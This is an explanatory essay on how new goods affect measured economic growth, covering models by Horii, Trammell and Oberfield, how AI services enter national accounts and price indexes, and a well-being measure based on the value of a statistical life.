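At this period's prices, this period's output is worth $4, from one dose of the newest medicine at $2 and two doses of the previous one at $1 each. Last period's output is worth $1 at the same prices, because all the doses people used then are now free except one, which costs $1. Growth is therefore 300%, and it will be 300% again next period. Statisticians who also used last period's prices, and left the newest medicine out of the price comparison, would measure growth of about 274% every time. The number of medicines rises by one each period, and the total number of doses by three.

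In the general version, a constant number of new goods arrives each year, and every good follows the same path of prices and quantities as it ages. Long-run growth is

g = −∫ σ(τ) × [p′(τ)/p(τ)] dτ,

where τ is a good's age, σ(τ) is the share of spending on goods of that age, and p(τ) is their quality-adjusted price relative to the newest good's. In words, growth is the average rate at which goods become cheaper as they age, weighted by spending. If people spend half their money on young goods that become 3% cheaper each year and half on older goods that become 1% cheaper, growth is 2%.

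For growth to stay positive and constant, new goods must keep arriving, their quality-adjusted prices must fall with age, and very old goods must take only a limited share of spending. Prices can rise in dollars, as long as they rise more slowly than nominal GDP per person. A good can even become more expensive late in its life, as antiques do, if people buy little of it by then. The limit on old goods is stricter, because spending on a good must shrink fast enough for its lifetime total to be finite. The total is finite if spending falls in proportion to 1/τ², where τ is the good's age. If spending falls only in proportion to 1/τ, the total keeps rising, old goods eventually take up nearly all of people's budgets, and growth fades to zero.

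Horii shows that an economy can keep growing if just one sector meets these conditions and keeps a constant share of spending, even if output in every other sector stagnates.

### Avoiding a finely tuned assumption

Most models of long-run growth produce steady growth only if one parameter has an exact value. In models that descend from Romer's, the number of new products each researcher invents per year is proportional to N^φ, where N is the number of existing products. With a fixed number of researchers, the number of products grows at a constant rate only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is larger, the number of products becomes infinite by a fixed date. If φ is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero. With φ at 0.5, for example, it is about 2% a year after a century and 0.2% after a millennium.

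Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and the evidence for it is poor. Horii cites estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is well below 1 in almost every industry they studied, and sometimes negative. One alternative is to assume that φ is smaller and the number of researchers keeps rising, but then growth must end when the population stops growing.

In Horii's own model the population is constant and φ is zero, so earlier inventions don't make new ones any easier. Producers of each good become more efficient with experience, but at a slowing rate. After τ years, productivity in a good is rising at a rate of

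β / [1 + (1 − ψ)βτ].

Here β is the rate at launch, and ψ describes how much past improvements help with further ones. If ε is the elasticity of substitution between goods, measured growth is

g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε).

In one of his numerical examples, β is 4%, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8. Productivity in a new good rises by 4% a year at first, by 2% a year after 250 years and by 0.8% a year after 1,000 years. Yet measured growth settles at 2% a year, because spending keeps moving to younger goods.

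This model also needs a favourable assumption. If ψ were 0.8 or lower, people would spend too much on old goods and growth would fade. But any value between 0.8 and 1 gives steady growth, whereas in the standard models even a small change in φ eliminates it. At a ψ of 0.85, for instance, growth is 1%.

In this model, how fast people invent new goods has no effect on long-run measured growth, as long as the rate is above zero. If researchers became twice as productive, twice as many goods would arrive each year, and well-being would eventually rise twice as fast on Horii's scale. Measured growth would increase at first and then return to 2%, because it is the value that new activity adds relative to the value of existing activity, and in the long run both would double.

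### Understated and illusory gains

Horii also compares measured growth with the growth of money-metric utility. At any given moment, money-metric utility grows Λ times as fast as real GDP, where Λ is greater than 1. The difference is the consumer surplus that statisticians miss when a good first goes on sale.

Suppose a good can bring someone at most 3 units of well-being, however cheap it becomes, and the amount they buy at launch brings 2. Its price reflects only the benefit of the last bit they bought, and at that price the whole purchase counts as 1. The statistics miss the other unit, so they count only 2 of the 3 units the good will ever provide. Λ is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, so measured growth of 2% goes with a 3% rise in money-metric utility. Over longer periods the gap widens, until no income at the starting prices would be enough to match the person's later well-being.

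Measured growth can also reflect gains that are much harder to interpret. In another of Horii's examples, each new medicine wipes out a disease. People buy one dose of each medicine at $2 when it is new, one at $1 in the next period, and none after that because nobody needs it. At the latest prices, growth is 50% per period. Growth would be the same if each good were a coat that went out of fashion.

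He therefore adds obsolescence to his model by letting the appeal of each good fade with age. If it fades at a constant rate, measured growth is positive whatever the elasticity of substitution, and faster fading means higher growth. Advertising that draws people to newer goods therefore raises measured growth even if those goods are no better than the old ones. If people value goods only for being new, their well-being doesn't rise on Horii's scale, although real GDP grows every year. Money-metric utility still rises, because people with this year's tastes would be worse off with last year's goods.

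### When every good becomes free

Trammell takes the idea to an extreme by describing an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited while real GDP grows at a constant rate. He compares it to the market for books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

In his example, an endless list of possible goods become free, each on a different date. Until then, a good's price is proportional to the time remaining, so a good that will be free in 20 years costs twice as much as one that will be free in ten. Having c units of a good gives a person 1 − e^(−c) units of well-being, which can never exceed 1. Everyone has the same amount of money to spend each year.

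Some goods are so many years from becoming free that even the first unit isn't worth buying. Trammell leaves the unit of time open, so this example assumes that people buy only goods that will be free within 200 years. They buy −ln i units of each good, where i is the time left until it becomes free, as a fraction of 200 years. Each row of the table covers the goods that will become free in one year.

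| Years until free | Units bought of each good | Share of spending | Yearly growth in quantity | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.11 | 0.19% | 5.3% | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.69% | 1.4% | 0.01 points |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.46% | 2.2% | 0.01 points |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.09% | 10.9% | 0.01 points |

Each of these 200 groups of goods adds 0.01 percentage points to growth, so real GDP grows by 2% a year. In the final years before a good becomes free, its quantity grows ever faster, but its share of spending shrinks just as quickly.

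The two effects cancel because of how people respond to falling prices. A group's contribution to growth is the value of the extra units people buy in a year, divided by all spending. With this formula for well-being, people buy about 0.69 extra units every time the price halves. A good's price takes 50 years to halve when the good is 100 years from being free, but only one year when it is two years from being free. People then add units 50 times as fast, but each unit costs one-fiftieth as much.

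Growth would be constant even without the exact cancellation, which depends on the formula. With the formula c/(1 + c) from the example of horses and phones, goods that are nearly free would contribute more than the others, and total growth would be 3% for the same 200-year range. That rate would stay the same because people would face the same pattern of prices every year. Each year, every good moves one place closer to being free, and another good takes its old place, with the same share of spending and the same growth rate.

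Measured growth stays finite only if the benefit from each good has a ceiling, because the value of all the extra units people buy over a good's life adds up to the total benefit it can ever provide. For example, if the benefit were ln(1 + c), people would keep spending a substantial amount on each good until it became free, and real GDP growth would be infinite.

Well-being in Trammell's example rises by the same amount every year, as it does in Horii's model. If people had never wanted anything beyond the goods that are already free, measured growth would have become infinite long ago, but people would be worse off.

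### Oberfield's moving wave of spending

Oberfield (2023), in *Inequality and Measured Growth*, describes a similar sequence of goods but reaches a different conclusion about living standards. Households move up a ranked list of goods as they become richer, so each good starts as a luxury and ends as a necessity, which economists have called a "flying geese" pattern. The distribution of spending shifts along the list without changing shape.

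General technological progress makes all goods cheaper at the same rate. Producers also learn from experience, so the goods that people spend most on become cheaper fastest. Measured growth is constant and equals the rate of general progress plus an amount that is larger when spending is concentrated on fewer goods.

Any one household gains from learning only temporarily, because by the time a good has become very cheap, the household is spending most of its money on goods further up the list, whose producers have had less practice. In the long run, living standards as Oberfield defines them therefore rise only at the general rate. With the values behind one of his charts, that rate is 2% a year, while measured growth is 2.4% by his approximate formula. If more progressive taxes made incomes more equal, rich and poor would buy more of the same goods and producers of those goods would learn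 faster. Measured growth would then be 2.5%, but living standards would still rise by 2% a year.

Measured growth is thus too high by Oberfield's standard and too low by Horii's. Horii uses money-metric utility at the starting prices, while Oberfield uses a score on which every household's well-being rises at the same constant rate. Oberfield also shows that no utility score always rises faster for the household whose measured real income is growing faster. A score based on one year's prices matches that ranking in that year but must reverse it at some other time.

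He assumes that general technology improves exponentially, so his model can't explain steady growth without exponential progress. The goods in his model are also never strictly new, because people already buy a tiny amount of each one before it becomes popular.

### Evidence from textiles, steel, cars and bar codes

These theories work only if goods gain a share of spending and later lose it. Trammell cites *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by the economist James Bessen (2019), as evidence that important categories of goods have done this. Bessen found that the number of production workers in American textiles, steel and car manufacturing rose for decades in each industry and then fell.

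In Bessen's model, employment and spending move together because competition keeps the price of cloth in line with the cost of the labour that goes into it, so spending on cloth equals the wages of the people who make it. Bessen also roughly estimated the price elasticity of demand near the beginning and end of each industry's history.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
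| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 10% fall in the price of cloth raises sales by about 25% and spending by about 13% if the elasticity is 2.13, but if it is 0.02, sales hardly change and spending falls by almost 10%. As each product became cheaper, spending on it should therefore have risen at first and fallen later. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans bought about a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more workers. Later productivity gains mostly reduced jobs, although imports also contributed to the decline after 1995.

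Bessen doubts that people simply satisfied one want and then moved on to the next, as they do in the flying-geese models. Demand took off after particular innovations arrived: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, real GDP per person rose 30-fold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton textiles fell about a thousandfold. This evidence is more of a problem for Oberfield's model than for Horii's or Trammell's, in which goods lose their share of spending because they become cheap.

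New products arrive quickly. *Product Creation and Destruction* (Broda and Weinstein, 2010) uses records from about 55,000 American households that scanned the bar codes of their purchases. The data include roughly 700,000 products and cover about 40% of consumer spending on goods. In a typical year, 40% of the households' spending went on products that had appeared in the previous four years, and 20% went on products that would disappear within the next four.

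Much of this turnover does not involve new kinds of goods, since a ketchup maker needs a new bar code just to change the size of the bottle. Broda and Weinstein estimated that consumers would have given up about 7% of their income to have the products of 2003 rather than those of 1994. Leaving out this gain overstates inflation by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which is substantial, but the gain is small given how much of the range was replaced. Their method also treats products as substitutes for one another, so it could not have detected a product with no equivalent among the old ones.

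### How much of past growth came about this way?

Economists have not yet measured how much of past growth came from a succession of goods that each improved for a while and then levelled off. Horii proves that such a succession could produce steady growth, but not that it did. Trammell offers only a "tentative guess" that a model of roughly this form helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since rising living standards replaced rising population as its main source. GDP figures alone cannot show whether this is right, because they could look exactly the same if every existing good had improved by 2% a year.

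To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to break down all spending by the age of the good and track quality-adjusted prices from when a good is launched until it is old. They could then see how much growth came from new goods and whether improvement slowed as goods aged. Bessen's data cover only three industries, though for up to two centuries. Broda and Weinstein's data cover far more products, but only for 1994 and 1999 to 2003, and mostly products sold by supermarkets, drugstores and general discount stores. Neither study covers services such as health care and education.

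Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a new good. They could treat the lighting in Nordhaus's history as one good, light, that rapidly became cheaper for two centuries, or as several goods (candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs), each of which improved for a time before something else replaced it. Horii defines a good as a group of products that use the same technology, which favours counting several goods. A researcher who counted only one would find the kind of exponential improvement that standard models assume.

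Growth may not even have been steady. Horii notes that the economist Thomas Philippon found that a straight line fits productivity better than an exponential curve does, over periods from a few decades to a few centuries. Along a straight line, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its growth rate gradually falls. On Philippon's account, growth has kept going over the long run only because major inventions, such as electricity, have occasionally made the line steeper.

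## AI services as a present test of the statistics

AI services have grown from almost no sales to a large industry within a few years, so economists can watch a good enter the national accounts while it is still new. Their prices also fall unusually fast, so the choice of deflator matters more than for almost any other product.

### Where AI spending goes

The same kind of computing can end up in almost any part of GDP, depending on who buys it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give examples like these:

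| Transaction | Place in US GDP |
|---|---|
| A consumer subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumer spending |
| OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model | Investment (research and development) |
| The Department of Defense runs a model on Microsoft's computers | Government spending |
| A foreign company uses a Google data centre in the US | Exports |
| A data centre buys servers from Mexico | Investment, offset by imports |
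| A carmaker uses AI on its production line | None directly, only through the value of the cars |

The deflator for AI services affects total real GDP growth only to the extent that consumers, governments and foreigners buy AI, or that companies buy it as an investment. Suppose a carmaker pays $100 for AI services and uses them to make cars that it sells to consumers for $1,000. GDP includes the $1,000 but doesn't add the $100, because the price of the cars already covers it. Now suppose the AI becomes 16 times better at the same price and the cars don't change. If statisticians counted this improvement, they would raise the AI company's real output. They would also have to lower the carmaker's real contribution by the same amount, since it now uses far more AI to make the same cars, so total real GDP would not change.

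Nobody knows how much of the output of AI services goes to final buyers and how much is used to produce other goods and services. Carpinelli and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a large share currently goes to final buyers, because companies outside the AI industry are only beginning to use AI services. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey think most AI production is an input to other goods and services.

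Investment in data centres is easier to see, but it adds less to GDP than the amount spent. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than a percentage point to annualised American growth. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the contribution was almost 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. Over the first nine months of the year, it averaged about a fifth of growth.

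Official categories make it hard to group AI transactions together. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe the problem from inside BEA in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The agency's detailed tables cover thousands of products, including three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but have no category for AI alone. AI chips fall under manufacturing, AI software under information, and much of the AI research under professional and business services, all in categories that also include products unrelated to AI.

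Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that some AI spending never counts as investment. A company that curates its own data, writes a library of prompts and retrains its staff usually records the cost as an ordinary expense, even if the benefits last for years. Its measured productivity falls while it does this work and rises later, when the benefits arrive. Many AI services are also free, or companies add them to existing software without raising the price.

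### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid the industry categories by starting their five-step estimate for the United States with electricity.

1. They take projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. For a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to power, so the power consumption of each type of chip tells them how many hours it ran.
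2. They multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting that type of chip. This gives spending on AI computing of $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. The figures include an imputed rent for chips that companies own and use themselves.
3. They assume that half the computing goes on inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and half on training and research. Companies publish very little about the true split.
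4. They deflate spending on inference with an index of AI prices.
5. They adjust training for better methods. The computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds a year, so the same computing does nearly three times as much.

The price index in the fourth step has the greatest effect on the result. AI companies charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey sort models into tiers by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and find the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. They link the monthly price changes with the Fisher formula. The price of a token at a fixed level of performance fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell about 94% a year, or 16-fold.

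Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold in 2024 while prices fell 16-fold, so real inference output rose 39-fold, or 3,798%. Training output rose almost ninefold, or 782%, because the amount of computing tripled and each unit did nearly three times as much. AI production as a whole grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

These totals are simple averages of the growth rates for inference and training, which is the old-price calculation from the bread and computers example. Applying the Fisher formula to the same annual figures gives about 1,750% for 2024. The totals also depend on the assumed split of computing between inference and training. If 70% went to inference, the old-price calculation would give about 2,890%.

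### An island of machines

To measure what AI adds to the economy, Korinek and McKelvey imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island with its own national accounts. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and invests in new models. Its chip imports also count as investment, so they cancel out. The island's "AI GDP" is what it produces minus what it imports.

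| Component in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Investment in models | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey set sales at 1.5 times the cost of inference, based on data about AI companies' profit margins, instead of using observed revenues. Most of the labour figure is a provisional assumption. One advantage of starting from computing is that the estimate includes free chatbots, which also use chips.

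In nominal terms, AI GDP grew about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines. In real terms, it grew about 2,600% a year, or 744-fold over the two years. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than US GDP in 2024.

That comparison has no useful meaning, because AI companies could not have sold anything like that much AI at 2023 prices. If we value output at 2025 prices instead and apply the same growth rates backwards, the island's output in 2023 falls from $42 billion to about $340 million. The choice of which year's prices to use changes the dollar amounts but not the growth rates.

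Korinek and McKelvey compare the island to a country that exports far more every year while its export prices collapse. The island's customers get much more for each dollar, but its share of the world's spending rises only slowly. Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades.

### How much could this add to US growth?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that counting the improvement in AI would have added at most 2 percentage points to American real GDP growth in 2024 and at most 4 points in 2025. The estimate assumes that all of the improvement reaches final output, but in the carmaker's case none of it did.

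Even the upper bound depends on the index formula. Suppose AI rises from 0.3% to 0.7% of spending in one year, roughly as it did in 2025 on their estimates, while its output grows 24-fold and all other output stays the same.

| Prices used | Growth in total output |
|---|---|
| Those of the first year | 6.9% |
| Those of both years (Fisher) | 3.7% |
| Those of each moment in turn | 1.6% |
| Those of the second year | 0.7% |

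The third row assumes that AI's output grows at a constant rate and its share of spending rises steadily. When a price falls this far within a year, even the Fisher formula approximates continuous chaining poorly. Linking the data every month would lower the result from 3.7% to nearly 1.6% without changing any assumption about quality.

Korinek and McKelvey accept Syverson's conclusion about the earlier productivity slowdown, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI already change headline growth much. They expect AI to matter more later because it may replace workers, whereas earlier computers mostly helped workers do their jobs. If buyers begin to compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's AI, the price may stop falling so fast. Growth in AI output would then show up as growth in spending, which the accounts already record.

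### What a benchmark score is worth to users

Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it ten questions a day. A year later they pay the same and ask as many questions, but a better model answers them. With a deflator that has fallen 94%, their measured consumption of AI is now about 16 times as large.

People who use a new AI model only to correct their spelling gain almost nothing, because the old model was already good enough. But for people who need a difficult proof that the old model always got wrong, 16 more wrong proofs would have been useless, so their true gain may be larger than any multiple of the old service. Comparing horses with phones raises the same problem on a larger scale.

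Market prices provide some support for the method. Weak and strong models are on sale at the same time, and a business that pays 16 times as much for the stronger one presumably finds it worth the money. But this is evidence only about buyers who choose to pay, and Korinek and McKelvey apply the deflator to everyone's use of AI, including free use. They list the gap between benchmarks and economic value as a limitation. The blog Conversable Economist makes the similar point that more speed and power may be very valuable up to some level and worth much less beyond it.

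High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. For a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave six models real tasks from their own organisation. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met the standard the researchers expect of employees.

The measured fall in price also depends heavily on the choice of test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold a year on another. Both are reasonable tests of mathematical ability, but a deflator based on the first would fall by 96% a year and one based on the second by 69%.

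### When no model could do it the month before

Each month, Korinek and McKelvey compare prices only for performance tiers that already existed in the previous month. If a model reaches a new tier in March, the tier first affects the index in April, through the change in its price since March. This delay is much shorter than the fifteen years it took for mobile phones to enter the consumer price index. But the index still leaves out the benefit of the tier's arrival, because it in effect treats the new capability as if it had been available in February at its March price.

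For some tasks, a better earlier price exists. Suppose a translator charges $50 for a document. An AI model then becomes able to do the same work for $5, and a year later the price is 30 cents. An index of AI prices includes only the fall from $5 to 30 cents, about 17-fold. For a customer who used to hire the translator, the price fell from $50 to 30 cents, about 167-fold. Just as official indexes tracked the price of lamps and missed the falling price of light, an index that compares AI only with earlier AI leaves out the drop in price when AI replaces something more expensive.

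This remedy works only for people who would have paid the translator. Many of the people who now translate documents with AI would never have spent $50, and their reservation price lies somewhere between the price of the AI service and $50. And if a model does something that no person could do, there is no earlier price to use.

Prices fall so quickly after a new AI capability appears that even a short delay in recording it matters. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of matching a score falls about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and about 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition lowers the price. A statistical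 agency that added each new tier one quarter late would miss a price fall of about two-thirds.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. Their average is close to the 16-fold fall that Korinek and McKelvey estimated from a different set of prices, so the finding that AI is rapidly becoming cheaper per unit of measured performance looks solid. Neither estimate measures what that performance is worth, since both rely on benchmarks.

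### One rise in spending, many growth rates

According to Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending on inference rose from $45.2 billion in 2024 to $109.6 billion in 2025. The table shows how much real growth this implies under different deflators.

| Fall in price over the year | Basis | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | A dollar buys the same amount of AI in both years | 142% |
| 25% | A very fast fall by the standards of official statistics | 223% |
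| 4.7-fold | Scores that models first reached two years earlier | 1,040% |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 3,050% |
| 16-fold | Korinek and McKelvey | 3,750% |
| 75-fold | Scores that models have only just reached | 18,100% |

Every row describes the same computers answering the same requests from the same people. The 75-fold fall is too large for the whole industry, because it applies only to the newest capabilities. Assuming no fall would ignore savings that any company can see on its bill. But an economist could defend figures from a few hundred percent to several thousand percent, depending on how much of the improvement in benchmark scores they think users value.

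Better data alone can't narrow this range to one answer, because users with different needs can gain very different amounts from the same model.

### What official statisticians plan

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling figures such as GDP. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition, the 2025 SNA, in March 2025, and the IMF (2025) encourages countries to implement it by 2029–2030.

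The previous edition of the national accounts standard did not mention AI. For the new one, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* recommends that countries show AI separately within computer software, the asset category it already belongs to. The cost of producing training data goes under data instead, so that statisticians don't count it twice. A company that buys a long-term licence for an AI system acquires an asset, while one that pays a regular subscription without a long-term contract buys a service.

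The guidance also says that improvements in AI should count as growth in real output. Its example is Stitch Fix, a company that uses AI to help its stylists choose clothes to send to customers, who return what they don't like. As the AI improves with use, customers keep more of the clothes. If Stitch Fix paid for the AI by subscription, statisticians should treat this improvement as a fall in the subscription's price. They could base the quality adjustment on the number of items customers keep, which the company can count. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and few of them have such a clear measure of quality.

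AI services received less attention than AI as an asset. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, someone complained that the draft chapter on digitalisation did not mention AI services, and the editors responded by proposing to add "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a paragraph on cloud computing.

Highfill and colleagues describe how the US BEA could build a satellite account for AI. Satellite accounts gather activity from many industries into one set of figures without changing GDP. BEA used one, for example, to estimate that the digital economy made up 10% of GDP in 2022. For AI, statisticians would define which products count, estimate the AI share of categories that mix AI with other products, and then work out which industries produce the AI products. They would probably need private data on sales and prices, because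 government agencies do not yet collect prices specifically for AI products and new official surveys would take many years.

Researchers are also trying to estimate the AI share of mixed categories. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, estimates this share for investment in the European Union using data on patents, university courses and the workforce.

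Brookings proposes a quicker measure, an index of how many tokens each industry and region uses, based on counts that AI companies already keep. This would show more clearly where AI is spreading than surveys of whether companies use AI at all. But it would be a poor measure of output. Answers to benchmark questions have been getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so token use could more than double without anyone asking more questions.

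Korinek and McKelvey want agencies to start building satellite accounts now, since earlier reforms, such as counting research as investment, took decades. Their figures for spending and computing capacity could go into such an account without any agreement on quality adjustment, but real output would require one. If the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall almost 30,000-fold between late 2026 and late 2030, when the target period for the new SNA ends. By then, an index that tracked only today's levels of performance would cover services that hardly anyone spends money on. Statisticians would have to keep adding new levels, each with no earlier price for comparison.

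## Measuring progress without comparing bundles of goods

Economists can deal with unfamiliar goods by comparing them more carefully with old ones. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a working paper by two MIT researchers who used AI to read almost a century of Sears catalogues and adjust prices for quality. They found that American consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using existing price indexes. But like other hedonic methods, this one can't value a good that has nothing in common with older ones.

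Trammell and Jones propose a measure that starts from what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying and doesn't compare goods across years. Someone who dies loses everything the rest of their life would have brought, including goods that no statistician has priced.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL).

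The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) acknowledges, because the figure is a value for small reductions in risk, not for a life as such. Few people would accept $10 million in return for certain death. The guidance assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of one in 10,000 would pay $2,000 to avoid twice the risk. This assumption stops being reasonable once the payment takes a large part of the person's income.

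Most estimates come from wages. If jobs with one extra death per 10,000 workers a year pay $1,000 a year more than otherwise similar jobs, the VSL is again $10 million.

### From safety to well-being

The VSL alone doesn't measure well-being, because it can rise either when life gets better or when people have so much money that an extra dollar matters little to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate these two causes.

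Let W be the well-being a person expects from the rest of their life, on a scale where death counts as zero. Let m be the marginal utility of money, which is the extra well-being they would get from spending one more dollar now.

1. A risk of death of size r costs the person r × W in expected well-being, and paying x dollars to avoid it costs them x × m. The most they would pay is therefore x = rW/m.
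2. The VSL is this payment divided by the risk, or W/m. So W = VSL × m, and W grows at the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of m.
3. Nobody can observe m directly, but saving decisions reveal how it changes. A dollar saved at interest rate i becomes 1 + i dollars a year later. People adjust their saving until a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as that larger sum next year, after allowing for their impatience. If they discount the future at a rate ρ, called the rate of time preference, m must be falling by about i − ρ a year.
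4. Growth in lifetime well-being is therefore

g_W = g_VSL + ρ − i.

If the VSL grows by 6% a year, the interest rate is 5% and ρ is 1%, lifetime well-being grows by 2% a year.

The earlier example of horses and phones shows why the interest rate matters. Suppose only one year of life is at stake. When people with $4 can buy only horses, their well-being is 0.8 and another dollar adds 0.04, so the VSL is 0.8 ÷ 0.04, or $20. When they can also buy phones for $1, their well-being is 1.33 and another dollar adds 0.11, so the VSL is $12. People are better off, but the VSL is 40% lower because an extra dollar adds more to their well-being when they can spend it on phones.

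A patient person who foresaw the arrival of phones would save for it even if they got back only 36 cents for every dollar, since each dollar would then be about 2.8 times as useful. The VSL is 0.6 times its old level, and 0.6 ÷ 0.36 is 1.67, the same factor by which well-being rises from 0.8 to 1.33. This change was infinite when measured in horses but is finite here because the scale measures well-being relative to death rather than to a basket of goods.

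Ratios on this scale also have a meaning, unlike ratios of ordinary utility scores. If one life is worth five times as much as another, a person who weighs outcomes by their probability would be indifferent between living the worse life for certain and taking a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the better life and a four-in-five chance of immediate death.

### Why it needs no deflator

If every price rises by an extra 5% a year, the VSL in dollars grows about 5 points faster and the interest rate is about 5 points higher, so the two changes cancel. In Trammell and Jones's slides from March 2026, the calculation for the United States from 1940 to 2024 is 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year in current dollars. Adjusted for inflation, it is 2.2 + 1 − 0.9, which is also 2.3%. Even a badly wrong deflator would give the same answer, as long as economists applied it to both the VSL and the interest rate.

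The method accounts for unfamiliar goods without anyone having to list them. A worker deciding whether extra pay is worth extra danger has some idea of what they would lose by dying, and today that includes antibiotics, free apps, clean air and political freedom. The method also counts the consumer surplus from these things, without the good-by-good experiments that GDP-B uses. It doesn't require people to have homothetic preferences or the same tastes every year. Trammell explains in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that the main requirement on preferences is that, at each date, a small change in spending has a definite effect on well-being.

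### Results for the United States

In a June 2026 working paper, Trammell and Jones find that the lifetime well-being of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. Conventional methods give a rough doubling because they put real consumption into a fixed formula such as ln(c/1,000), where c is yearly spending in today's dollars and a life on $1,000 a year is assumed to be no better than death. Under this formula, raising someone's spending from $10,000 to $50,000 increases their well-being only from 2.3 to 3.9.

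The slides break the result down by period. For the interest rate, they use the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus 1 percentage point. Investors accept a low return on bills because they are so convenient to hold, and the extra point allows for this.

| Period | VSL growth | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
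| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 1% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 1% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Growth of 2.3% a year compounds to a 6.9-fold rise over the period. Another version, which assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, gives a 5.1-fold rise.

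In the table, well-being rose to 8.7 times its 1940 level by 1980 and has since fallen by about a fifth. It is hard to believe that a period that brought the internet and better medicine left Americans with so much less to live for, or that well-being grew nine times as fast in the 1940s as in the 1950s. Swings like these probably come mostly from errors in the estimates. The working paper, as quoted by Faster, Please!, describes the calculation as "just suggestive."

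### Which interest rate?

A one-percentage-point error in the interest rate changes estimated growth in well-being by one percentage point a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.3 over 84 years. The slides show this effect for the version in which the VSL is proportional to income.

| Interest rate | Well-being in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
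| Plus 3 points | About 1 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

If the true rate is 4 points above the bill rate, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. The choice of ρ, the rate of impatience, matters just as much. In Trammell's earlier calculation, which used the bill rate, well-being rose about 6.7-fold by 2024 with a ρ of zero and 36-fold with a ρ of 2%. Interest rates can't determine ρ, because they reflect both impatience and the falling value of money.

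There is a case for a higher rate. Shares have returned several percentage points a year more than Treasury bills over the long run, and many households borrow at rates well above the bill rate. But part of the return on shares compensates investors for risk, and Trammell and Jones have not worked out how to handle risk. They say in their slides that some ways of handling it make growth in well-being negative.

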